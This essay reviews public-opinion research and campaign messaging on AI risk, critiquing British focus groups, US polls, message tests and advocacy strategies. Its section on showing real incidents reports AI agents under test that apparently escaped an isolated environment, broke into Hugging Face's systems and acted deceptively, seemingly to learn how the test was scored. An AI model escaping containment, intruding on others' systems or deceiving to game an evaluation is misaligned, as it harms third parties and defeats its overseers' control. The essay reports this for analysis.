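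Restrictions also hurt some people more than others. Many of the scientists, officials and journalists who urged everyone to stay at home could do much of their work there, while a waiter could lose his job. Like the French drivers who opposed the carbon tax, he could believe the danger was real and still resent the people telling him what to do about it. Rules on AI would probably cause less of this resentment if they applied mainly to large companies. But if a government had to shut down widely used AI systems in an emergency, the people who relied on them for income would bear much of the cost.

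### After living through a pandemic

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's 2025 survey, Republicans and Democrats still differed in their trust in scientists, though they did not yet differ over AI. Disputes over masks, lockdowns and vaccines during the pandemic probably contributed to this gap, but the parties had already been arguing over climate science for years. People who warn about AI might therefore do better not to rely on a general appeal to trust scientists.

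In YouGov's August 2025 poll on the most likely causes of human extinction, Americans chose a pandemic less than half as often as nuclear war. They had recently lived through COVID-19, which one might expect to have made the next pandemic much less abstract.

That question was about extinction, so it is a poor guide to how much people worry about another COVID-19. The pandemic may even have reassured some people, because it killed millions and humanity survived. Robert Kates noticed something similar among people living on flood plains, who treated the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. An AI disaster that killed a few thousand people might convince the public both that AI was dangerous and that it could never do anything much worse.

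### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pandemics have happened many times, so an expert who warns of one can point to the 1918 flu as proof that it is possible. She can still be badly wrong about a particular virus, as experts were about swine flu in 1976. They had only a few well-documented pandemics to learn from, and one leading specialist inferred that another was due soon because outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968 had come exactly eleven years apart. Researchers who warn about losing control of AI have no past AI catastrophes to work from, so they have to rely more on argument and smaller incidents.

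Scientists also know how a virus spreads and can identify a new strain in a laboratory, although in 1976 they could not measure how deadly that strain would be. Experts still disagree about whether an AI system could acquire the abilities and aims that would make it uncontrollable. Sceptics about AI may doubt that this could happen at all, whereas those who question a pandemic warning usually dispute how bad the pandemic will be.

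The public health profession has its own agencies, laboratories and legal powers, so when someone warns about a virus, particular people are responsible for responding. Some governments now have institutes that test AI, but much of the expertise belongs to the companies that build it. An AI developer who warns about the technology can be accused of creating the danger, an accusation nobody could make against David Sencer, the CDC director, when he warned about swine flu in 1976.

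If no AI catastrophe happens, it may also be harder to tell whether precautions were needed. After New Year 2000, people could compare the United States with Italy, which had prepared much less for the Y2K bug. But if one country regulated AI strictly and another didn't, a system that escaped control in the second could harm both. If neither was harmed, comparing them would therefore reveal little about whether the first country's rules had been necessary.

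Governments could still borrow Neustadt and Fineberg's idea of a trigger by agreeing in advance which kinds of AI incident would lead to which restrictions. They could then prepare without treating the worst case as certain. This would work only if the incident came long enough before a catastrophe for them to act. Leading sceptics of the swine flu programme later told Neustadt and Fineberg that, if they had the vaccine, they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak. Nobody knows whether governments would have that long to respond to a dangerous AI system.

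## What British focus groups made of long-term AI risk

In April 2026, an online focus group discussed whether AI could escape human control. Kirstie, a parent from the East Midlands, called the idea "scaremongering" and said it reminded her a little of the arrival of the year 2000, when people worried about the year 2000 bug. Daniel Stone quotes her in *The UK AI Compass* (2026), a study that combined a national survey, five focus groups and a test of five political messages.

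### Who took part and who paid

YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults online for Stone between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The sample included extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters in closely fought constituencies, and Stone weighted the answers to match the adult population. Weighting costs precision. His margin of error of 2.7 points is what a simple random sample of

0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.027)² ≈ 1,300 people

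would give, so small differences between subgroups may be noise.

Stone then sorted respondents into six "mindsets" using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer questions in similar patterns. The last two columns of the table show how persuasive people in each mindset found two of the messages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Long-term risk message | Copyright message |
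|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | 71 | 73 |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 77 | 84 |
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | 68 | 70 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | 71 | 83 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | 70 | 73 |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | 63 | 66 |

The five focus groups, with 48 participants in total, met over Zoom between 13 and 17 April 2026. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the web version of the study by Diffusion, which Stone runs, explains that four groups each matched one mindset. The fifth consisted of women in seats Labour narrowly holds who were thinking of leaving the party. Disengaged Traditionalists had no group of their own, although they are the largest mindset and the one with the fewest people in professional, managerial and administrative jobs. Two groups consisted largely of professionals,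 and Stone often quotes people such as NHS clinicians, a senior engineer and an employment lawyer. The focus groups therefore provide the least evidence about the people who matter most to the argument about class.

The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work. Stone states that it had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions, and he declares no competing interests. He also thanks two of its staff for guidance, and the project's summary page describes the survey as a partnership with the foundation. None of this shows that the foundation influenced the results. A more obvious source of bias is that Stone wants stronger regulation of AI and wrote the study partly to help people win it. He helpfully labels his strategic advice as his own judgement, but he also interprets a good deal in the passages that describe the findings.

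### Who worries and who expects to gain

Most people in the survey were concerned about the future of AI (69%), and few were excited (19%). Non-graduates were more likely to be concerned (72%), but most graduates were too (63%). The difference is probably too large to be chance. Among graduates, 25% were excited, compared with 15% of people whose education had ended at or before GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16.

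Combining education with age and gender produces much larger differences. The summary page of Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports net scores, apparently the share excited minus the share concerned. Men under 50 with degrees scored −7, while women over 50 without degrees scored −79. The same page claims that age, income and where people live reveal little about what they think of AI, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. Stone argues that his mindsets predict people's views better than demographics do, but that is almost inevitable because he built them from attitudes to AI, including how concerned people were.

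Asked who would benefit most from AI, 68% chose the wealthiest households and corporations, 10% chose working people and the middle class, and 22% were unsure. Stone reports that participants in all five groups raised this unprompted. When asked who would benefit, Mira replied, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said AI was "for those people up there". These participants associated the elite with the people who would profit from AI, and hardly at all with those who warn about it.

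Nobody in any of the groups could name a person they trusted on AI. Karim, an NHS scientist, complained that there was "no Brian Cox for AI", referring to the physicist who presents popular television programmes.

Many Britons in the survey took catastrophic dangers seriously. 32% were extremely concerned about AI taking control of nuclear weapons, slightly more than the 29% who were extremely concerned about it replacing low-paid jobs. But they thought AI was much more likely to replace low-paid jobs. And when they named the issues that mattered most to them, the cost of living came first at 29%, while AI was in the low single digits. In American polls, too, people express high concern about AI but give it low priority.

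### Three objections from one room

Two other people in Kirstie's group agreed with her. Freya said "you can just turn it off" by pulling out the plug. Dionne thought it was "just silly" to imagine that people would become prisoners of AI.

Stone writes that participants "actively refused" arguments about loss of control, but he supports this by quoting only three of his 48 participants, who had all heard one another in the same session. He also quotes Rashid, a retired man from the Midlands, who compared AI to a god "that could destroy our whole society". The published quotations don't show how many participants agreed with Freya and how many with Rashid.

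Stone concludes from the three comments that talk of existential risk "misreads the timing of the concern". None of the three was talking about timing, though Stone may be right about the public. Kirstie's point was that experts had raised a false alarm before. The year 2000 may be a poor example because of the prevention paradox, but it is sensible to ask about the record of people who predict disasters.

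Freya made a factual claim about how AI works, and it deserves a factual reply. Someone worried about loss of control would say that a program can run on many computers at once, that its owners may not notice a problem in time, and that a sufficiently capable system might act to avoid being switched off. Freya could answer that no system had done anything close to this. She spoke three months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, and we don't know whether they changed her mind.

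Many Britons who share her confidence that AI can be unplugged may still doubt that anyone has the authority to do it. In the survey, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% preferred to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. Rory, who runs a children's mental health service in Scotland, said the power to switch systems off was missing.

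The most informed critic in the groups was Millie, a postdoctoral researcher whom Stone describes as an insider in AI safety. She thought the field paid too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes and too little to harms already happening. Stone takes this as a sign that the subject is too remote even for insiders. But Millie placed herself between the two camps and said both had "bits they're missing", which is a much milder criticism than Kirstie's.

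### Brains, machines and journeys

The survey also asked people to explain AI as if to a friend who knew little about it. Stone sorted the metaphors in 2,758 usable answers and compared them with 465 examples from an elite group that included members of parliament, company executives, civil servants and academics.

| Metaphor | Example from the public | Public | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain or body | "Computers trying to be human" | 24% | 5% |
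| Machine | Autocorrect on a larger scale | 22% | 8% |
| Myth or monster | "You're playing with fire. Terminator" | 11% | Not given |
| Fake | "Unreal imitations of everything!" | 8% | Not given |
| Power and status | A digital assistant or junior helper | About 8% | 0% |
| Journey | None given | 2% | 19% or 25% |

The web version gives about 19% for journeys and the PDF gives 25%. Stone calls the comparison only directional because the elite sample is small. In both versions, politicians and executives were far more likely than the public to talk about a path forward, while the public talked about what AI is like.

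Stone attributes this to a gap between elite and public thinking, but the different tasks could explain much of it. A minister defending a policy in parliament naturally talks about next steps. If her neighbour asked her what AI was, she might well compare it to a brain. A fair test would put the same question to both groups.

The metaphors help explain why people react so differently to the same warning. Someone who thinks of AI as a machine will probably expect it to have an off switch, as Freya did. Deepak, a senior engineer, called it "statistical pattern matching" and said that the word "intelligence" was marketing. To someone who thinks AI is fake, a warning that it will outwit humanity sounds like part of the sales pitch. People who left school at 16 described AI as fake more than twice as often as graduates did (12% compared with 5.5%), and they were also more likely to use no metaphor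 at all. This is some evidence of a class difference in how people picture AI, but age may explain part of it, since older people also described AI as fake far more often and tend to have less education.

### The dial test

In the dial test, respondents used a slider that started at 50 (neutral) to rate how persuasive five short recordings were. The recordings played in random order, and respondents also gave each one a single considered rating after it ended.

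The long-term message warned that AI could surpass human intelligence, design bioweapons or set off systems that nobody could control, and that people might lose "the ability to step in". It urged the government to build safeguards and ended by warning that there might be no second chance, but it did not mention extinction.

| Message | After 10 seconds | At the end | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
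| Make AI companies get creators' consent and pay them | 61.8 | 73–75 | 75.4 |
| Give an independent regulator power to switch off unsafe AI | 61.4 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say in automation | 61.9 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control in the long term | 53.9 | 66.1 | 70.4 |
| Support innovation and growth with clear rules | 62.5 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

The long-term message scored lowest at both points while people were listening, much as extinction came last in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. In the considered ratings, it overtook the message about growth and was only 1.8 points behind the one about workers. Its rating of 70 out of 100 suggests that most listeners found it fairly persuasive, although Stone calls it "the argument people do not engage with".

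He also concludes that the message "benefits from thought". Part of the apparent recovery comes from how he measured it. He compares the considered rating with the average position of the slider during the recording, and that average includes the early seconds, when the slider had only just left 50. Measured from the end of the recording, the improvement was

70.4 − 66.1 = 4.3 points.

The message about workers gained 3.4 points on the same measure, so the long-term message was not unusual. Oddly, the average slider position sank to 49.7 during a reflection period after the long-term recording ended, yet people then rated the message at 70.4. They are unlikely to have changed their minds twice, so perhaps some of them handled the slider differently once there was nothing to listen to.

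A bigger difficulty is that a low position on the slider could mean that people disliked the message or that they disliked the prospect it described. When scores fell at a line in the workers' message about companies replacing British workers with AI, Stone decided that people disliked the prospect, not the message. He also read lower scores for the regulator message as "sharper concern", but for the long-term message he read higher scores as concern and lower ones as a failure to engage. All of these readings are possible, but he gives no rule for choosing between them. Someone who moved the slider down on hearing the word "bioweapons" may have been bored, unconvinced or frightened.

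The messages also differed in more than their subject. The copyright message blamed "US tech firms led by billionaires" for taking people's work and called this robbery. The long-term message blamed nobody, and its remedy was much vaguer than a legal power to switch systems off. Its weak start could be due to the distant danger, the lack of a culprit or the wording. Stone would have needed a second version of the long-term message to separate these explanations, one that accused particular companies of building something they could not control.

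Even so, the considered ratings offer some evidence against the argument about class. Of the Pragmatic Sceptics, 72% belonged to social grades ABC1 (professional, managerial and administrative households), compared with 48% of Disengaged Traditionalists. Both groups rated the long-term message at 71, but they were ten points apart on copyright. If distance from necessity made people receptive to remote dangers, the larger gap should have been on the long-term message. The mindsets are only a rough stand-in for class, since nearly half of the Disengaged Traditionalists were also in the higher grades.

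### The Alarmed Populists

Almost all of the Alarmed Populists were concerned about AI, fewer than 1% were excited, and only 3% trusted the government to control it. Stone believes they fear losing control of AI altogether. Yet their average score while listening to the long-term message was only about 54, but afterwards they rated it at 77, higher than any other mindset group did.

Stone thinks that technocratic language fails to reach these people and that they need to see someone in charge. Another possibility is that they moved the slider down because the recording alarmed them, which would also explain a low score followed by a high rating. Or they may give high considered ratings to anything critical of AI. They also rated the messages about copyright, workers and the regulator at least 20 points above their average slider positions for each. The exception was the message about growth,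 which they rated lower afterwards.

The evidence that they fear loss of control more than other people do is also fairly thin. Stone relies on their metaphors, 18% of which involved myths, monsters or science fiction, compared with 11% for the public as a whole. In a separate question, 91% of the group wanted to rein in billionaires who were using AI to get richer at the expense of jobs and wages, and 85% wanted to rein in billionaires who were using it to take over people's lives and the country. The text describes the takeover version as slightly more popular among the most populist mindsets, but in this group it was the less popular of the two.

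### Dread and blame

Stone's most ambitious claim is that fear of AI leads people to give up unless they have somebody to blame. He based it on laddering, a market research technique. He searched the transcripts for chains that led from something a participant mentioned to what it does, then to how it feels, and then to what she thought was ultimately at stake. He found 282 chains and combined them into a map.

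One route on the map, which Stone calls the "Resignation Sink", starts with AI, ChatGPT or robots performing surgery. It passes through the thought that machines are outpacing us, then through dread and exhaustion, and ends with a feeling of having lost control over one's own life. The other route, which he calls the "Sovereignty Bridge", starts with the rich and powerful, or with British books and music that companies use to train AI. It passes through the idea that the industry writes its own rules, and ends with national sovereignty and a demand that institutions act.

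The map plausibly describes two ways of talking, but it is much weaker evidence that naming a culprit moves people from despair to action. Stone classed people as "activated" if they believed that institutions could still act on AI and were worth pressing to do so. It is therefore unsurprising that their chains tended to end in demands for institutions to act. Only 13 participants were activated, 9 were "resigned", and the other 26 were a mixture of both. Stone did the coding himself, with an AI model as a cross-check, and describes the result as interpretive. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already feel powerless may be more inclined to talk about machines than about politicians.

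His own survey contains some evidence against the idea that fear paralyses people. Alarmed Populists felt the most dread, but 57% of them had signed a petition in the past year and roughly a quarter had contacted their member of parliament. Among Market Optimists, 45% had taken no political action. The petitions were not necessarily about AI.

Stone also uses the map to explain why talk of dependence on American technology did better than talk of existential risk, but he never compared the two directly. The evidence about America comes from a question on how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. The share who said "extremely" or "very" rose from 53% to 63% when the question mentioned reliance on the United States. Respondents didn't rate that wording with a slider, and none were asked a version that mentioned loss of control.

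### What Stone advises

Stone advises campaigners to start with shared values, name a villain, then offer a remedy. He says the villain should be a handful of American technology billionaires, never AI itself. He calls naming an actor, a harm and a remedy the "single strongest predictor" of a message's success. No analysis of five messages that differed in subject, tone and wording could establish that, but the claim is consistent with his results, since the three messages that blamed companies had the highest considered ratings.

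Some of his advice goes beyond his findings or conflicts with them. He urges campaigners to start with the public's own metaphors, but the one he recommends, AI as something people build on firm foundations, made up 0.4% of the metaphors the public used. He justifies this choice on the grounds that the metaphor is close to the more popular one of a machine.

He also argues that advocates don't need the public to understand how AI works, only to support strong rules. That may be sound advice for winning a vote, but it would leave Freya's objection unanswered, because blaming billionaires gives her no reason to think that pulling the plug might fail. She could support a regulator and still think loss of control is a fantasy.

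### Americans answering aloud

*Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, collected recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in the United States between 23 March and 3 April. Unlike Freya, they answered without hearing what anyone else thought, but nobody could ask them what they meant.

When asked simply how they felt about AI, the largest group of respondents, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said, unprompted, that even the builders of AI did not seem to be in control of it. The British groups likewise talked mostly about everyday harms and only occasionally about loss of control. YouGov also sorted Americans' interview answers about AI into 13 themes, including long-term existential risk, so the idea does occur to some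 people.

Slingshot Strategies raised existential risk directly only by quoting Elon Musk, who had called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The firm reports that his warnings "landed with many respondents", but that a majority did not trust him to manage the danger. Several people pointed out that he was building AI himself. Others thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most to managing it. Since the question was whether they trusted Musk, the answers are better evidence of what people thought of him than of how many believed the warning.

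Respondents spoke much more personally about work. After hearing an AI executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition, and people talked about their own jobs and households.

Concrete detail did not always make people more worried, though, since a real example can also make a technology seem useful. Many were sceptical when asked a general question about AI in war that also described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But when they heard that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group expressed support. The two questions differed in several ways, so the detail may not have caused the change.

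## Whether to lead with extinction, present harms or a real incident

Campaigners who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about what to tell people first. Some start with harms listeners already worry about, such as lost jobs. Others say straight away that AI could kill everyone. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to describe something AI agents actually did.

Most of the evidence comes from people who favour one of these approaches, and they have measured different things. People may prefer one message to the others without believing it, and those who do believe it may still not write to their senator.

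### Jobs and children first

The main evidence for starting with present harms is a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who wanted to know which warnings would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

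With this design, each message appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,540 times.

The simplest way to score a message in a MaxDiff test like this is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. The counts in this table are invented.

| Message | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
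| Popular | 3,540 | 1,240 | 530 | (1,240 − 530) ÷ 3,540 ≈ +0.20 |
| Unpopular | 3,540 | 600 | 1,130 | (600 − 1,130) ÷ 3,540 ≈ −0.15 |
| Forgettable | 3,540 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Divisive | 3,540 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

People pick one "best" and one "worst" message in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero, however compelling the messages are overall. People may therefore have found a low-scoring message about extinction fairly compelling. A message that divides people can also get the same score as one that nobody picks as either, although a campaign that needs letters from one voter in a hundred might much prefer the divisive one.

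In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

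Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the theme's score. Even so, an AI-assisted attack with such weapons is a large, hypothetical disaster too. If people were simply unmoved by such disasters, this theme should have scored about as low as existential risk.

The messages were shown so many times that sampling error matters less than which messages were chosen. Three sentences cannot represent everything a person might say about extinction, and a single message can lower a whole theme's average. One mental health message, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, lowered that theme's average from about zero to below zero.

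Respondents chose between sentences on a screen, and the test also did not check whether they later signed anything or took any other action. They made these choices before the break-ins and warnings of 2026, after which national polls found widespread fear for human survival. A sentence about extinction that sounded like a film plot in October 2025 might have reminded people of the news a year later.

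Some evidence also suggests that worry about jobs does not easily become political. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about AI and employment but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. An accountant may find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction, but respond by taking a course in data analysis rather than by seeking political change.

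Trippenbach and colleagues also used their five-country survey to look for people who would be easy to mobilise, and they recommend two groups. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are highly educated, protest more than most people and fear for their own white-collar jobs. The "World Guardians" are fairly affluent, vote and sign petitions, and feel less threatened at work, but are almost twice as likely as the average respondent to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. It makes sense to start with people who already take part in politics, but even a campaign about everyday harms might then consist largely of educated or comfortable people, and critics could still call it an elite concern.

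### Saying that AI could kill everyone

Nate Soares thinks campaigners are too timid. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote shortly before the book came out, he argues that if speakers sound ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful.

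Soares illustrates this with a dinner he attended with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest said only that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a far bigger worry, and that this could begin within three years.

Soares also argues that a modest request makes a grave warning look dishonest. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. As Soares describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and he asks why anyone who expected AI to kill everybody would propose that. He noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for established companies, as if AI were an ordinary industry. Soares had advised the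 bill's drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to demand much stronger rules.

Someone who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

His other evidence is the praise that prominent readers gave the book. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book in private. The endorsements show that a blunt warning does not automatically repel serious people, but a commuter who reads one sentence may not react like a retired general who has read a whole book.

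ControlAI, the campaign group that sponsored the SciShow episode, speaks bluntly to legislators about extinction. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, it briefs British members of parliament individually on the subject and asks them to support binding regulation in public. ControlAI (2026) reports that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed its campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

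These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody will listen to talk of extinction, but they are weaker evidence that the message itself persuaded politicians. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that supporters introduced the group to colleagues, constituents wrote in, and members found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. Backing a campaign is also much less risky for a politician than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

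*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accepts that ControlAI persuaded parliamentarians by leading with extinction but argues that the public needs a different opening. It cites the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite an increase in warnings about existential risk. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, cite the same survey among their sources for saying that such concern was steady at around 60%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the supposed fall is poor evidence that talking about extinction backfires.

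Soares tried his approach on the public at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before the audience asked questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at understanding what people value. Kestin and Soares report the effect on opinion in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

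The rise in the median risk estimate, from 50% to 70%, makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

The audience was also unusual. About 180 people came on a weekday evening to hear about a book that predicts everyone's death, and only 89 of them are in the results. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only one had heard nothing about the subject before. The finding that 60% of people with little prior knowledge raised their estimate comes from just 15 people. Some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

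Kestin and Soares also compare their audience with two groups surveyed earlier on the same sentence about extinction. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The surveys differed in timing and method, but nothing in them suggests that students at an elite university were especially receptive to the warning.

### On the doorstep

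In spring 2026, a volunteer canvassed in Manhattan for Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who supported AI safety rules. The volunteer had done about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020 and had never seen voters respond so well to an issue. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, the resulting LessWrong post, reports that about 90% of voters had the full conversation about AI, and that four to eight conversations an hour were persuasive.

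A conversation counted as persuasive if the volunteer judged that the voter had become at least 15% more likely to support Bores, and if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and postcode. This measure relies heavily on the volunteer's judgement. It also covers only people who stopped to talk, in one of the most highly educated parts of the country, and the post limits its conclusion to college-educated voters. Bores lost the primary in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). That is only weak evidence against his message, because primary voters have many other reasons for choosing a candidate.

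The volunteer did not really lead with extinction either. The claims that worked were milder, for example that "we could lose control over it" or that the companies building AI did not know how it worked. The volunteer thought telling people everyone would die soon would only demotivate them. So the post supports talking about AI safety on the doorstep, but hardly supports Soares's advice to be as blunt as possible.

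A commenter on the post doubted that voters had understood the phrase. The commenter argued that most people who dislike AI dislike how employers, governments and large companies use it, and that by losing control they mean having no say in those decisions. They would not think of a machine taking over the world unless they were talking about a film. The commenter compared the canvasser to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and assumes they believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are worried that other people do.

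Another commenter had found that ordinary people mainly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world, and that they treat the question about jobs more seriously. The volunteer replied that people might not need to agree on the meaning, since astronomers and UFO enthusiasts can both campaign for better telescopes.

Better wording can settle part of this dispute. In late September 2026, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. If a few billionaires ran it for their own benefit, humans would still control it, so a voter who feared only the billionaires should have answered differently. The result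 suggests that many people can entertain the researchers' idea once someone spells it out, but it doesn't show that they have it in mind when a pollster says "lose control".

*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes how a canvasser, with help from two friends, asked 101 people in New York and New Jersey about AI, half on their doorsteps and the rest in parks and streets. About ten of the interviews were in Spanish. The interviewers told people that some companies were trying to build AI "far smarter than any human at nearly everything". Almost everyone worried that it could become too powerful for humans to control. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on whether companies should develop it, only two wanted them to do so under current rules or as fast as possible.

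The sample was small and missed people who refused to talk. But the canvasser deliberately went to poorer neighbourhoods, and the most productive session was in one with a reputation for murders. This is some evidence against the idea that only comfortable people will discuss superintelligence.

The interviews also showed how easily people misunderstand such questions. At least one person took "controls on developing more powerful AI" to mean that politicians would gain control of the AI. Others said they hated AI, then opposed candidates who wanted limits on it, apparently because they had missed the word "limits". Some of those most excited about AI seemed relaxed because they thought superhuman AI was impossible, and a few refused to consider it even hypothetically. When people say humans might lose control, a pollster could check what they mean by asking who or what would be in control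 instead.

### Showing what has already happened

In summer 2026, Engagious dial-tested a script with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and finally to proposed rules.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives. The full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face became public before the second round, which was held on 13 and 20 August. Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with that story. Participants had dismissed future dangers as conjecture in July, but now found them plausible. Most had not heard of the break-in before, and many were horrified.

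The incident began when OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Participants were also told in the script that the AI had been deceptive. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the test was scored.

A campaigner who describes this as a machine's bid for freedom is therefore exaggerating. The real story may be more useful anyway, because it shows that an AI system can do harm without hating anyone, which researchers have been trying to explain for years. Agents can break into another company's computers in pursuit of something as mundane as a marking scheme. The story also gives listeners a reason to doubt the claim by Freya, in Stone's British focus group, that people can simply pull the plug.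 However, the agents were a long way from resisting a determined effort to stop them.

Engagious attributes the improvement to the incident, but it had changed other parts of the script too. In July, participants were unimpressed by the argument that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it did not feel dumber. In August, Engagious replaced this with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to what followed. Engagious did not publish the group sizes or scores, so nobody else can judge how large the improvement was or whether chance could explain it.

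As participants in the August groups became more persuaded, they brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover seem fictional, but perhaps a real event had given these participants a reason to take the fiction seriously.

If Engagious is right about the incident, mentioning it helps with two of the three complaints behind the phrase "elite intellectual play". The incident is evidence that AI systems can do some of what researchers feared, and listeners don't have to trust Altman's predictions to accept that his company's agents broke into someone else's servers. It helps less with the complaint about remoteness, because few people had a Hugging Face account.

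### What the randomised tests found

None of these campaigns compared the three openings in a controlled experiment, but several randomised studies have tested parts of the question. In one of them, by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms. This suggests that a campaigner who starts with extinction will not necessarily make listeners care less about bias or fraud.

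In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave people several pages to read between January and May 2026. Of the 815 people in their analysis, 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The rest read neutral descriptions of AI, some of which used human-like language, such as saying that the systems "think". This language made little or no difference to readers' opinions, so campaigners probably don't need to worry about whether to use it.

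The articles about catastrophe made readers' views of AI's effect on society more negative and lowered their confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The responses were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the figure was about 37. Bayes factors don't measure how far opinions moved.

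The results were inconclusive about whether the warnings changed readers' views on humans losing control of AI. Only 97 people read the warnings, and they answered different questions on this subject before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so the random assignment does not help show what caused any change. For example, answering the same kind of question twice might itself have affected their answers.

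The fall in confidence in safety testing could be awkward for campaigners, because many want governments to require these tests. A reader who concludes that the tests don't work may instead support a ban on dangerous systems, or may decide that nothing can be done.

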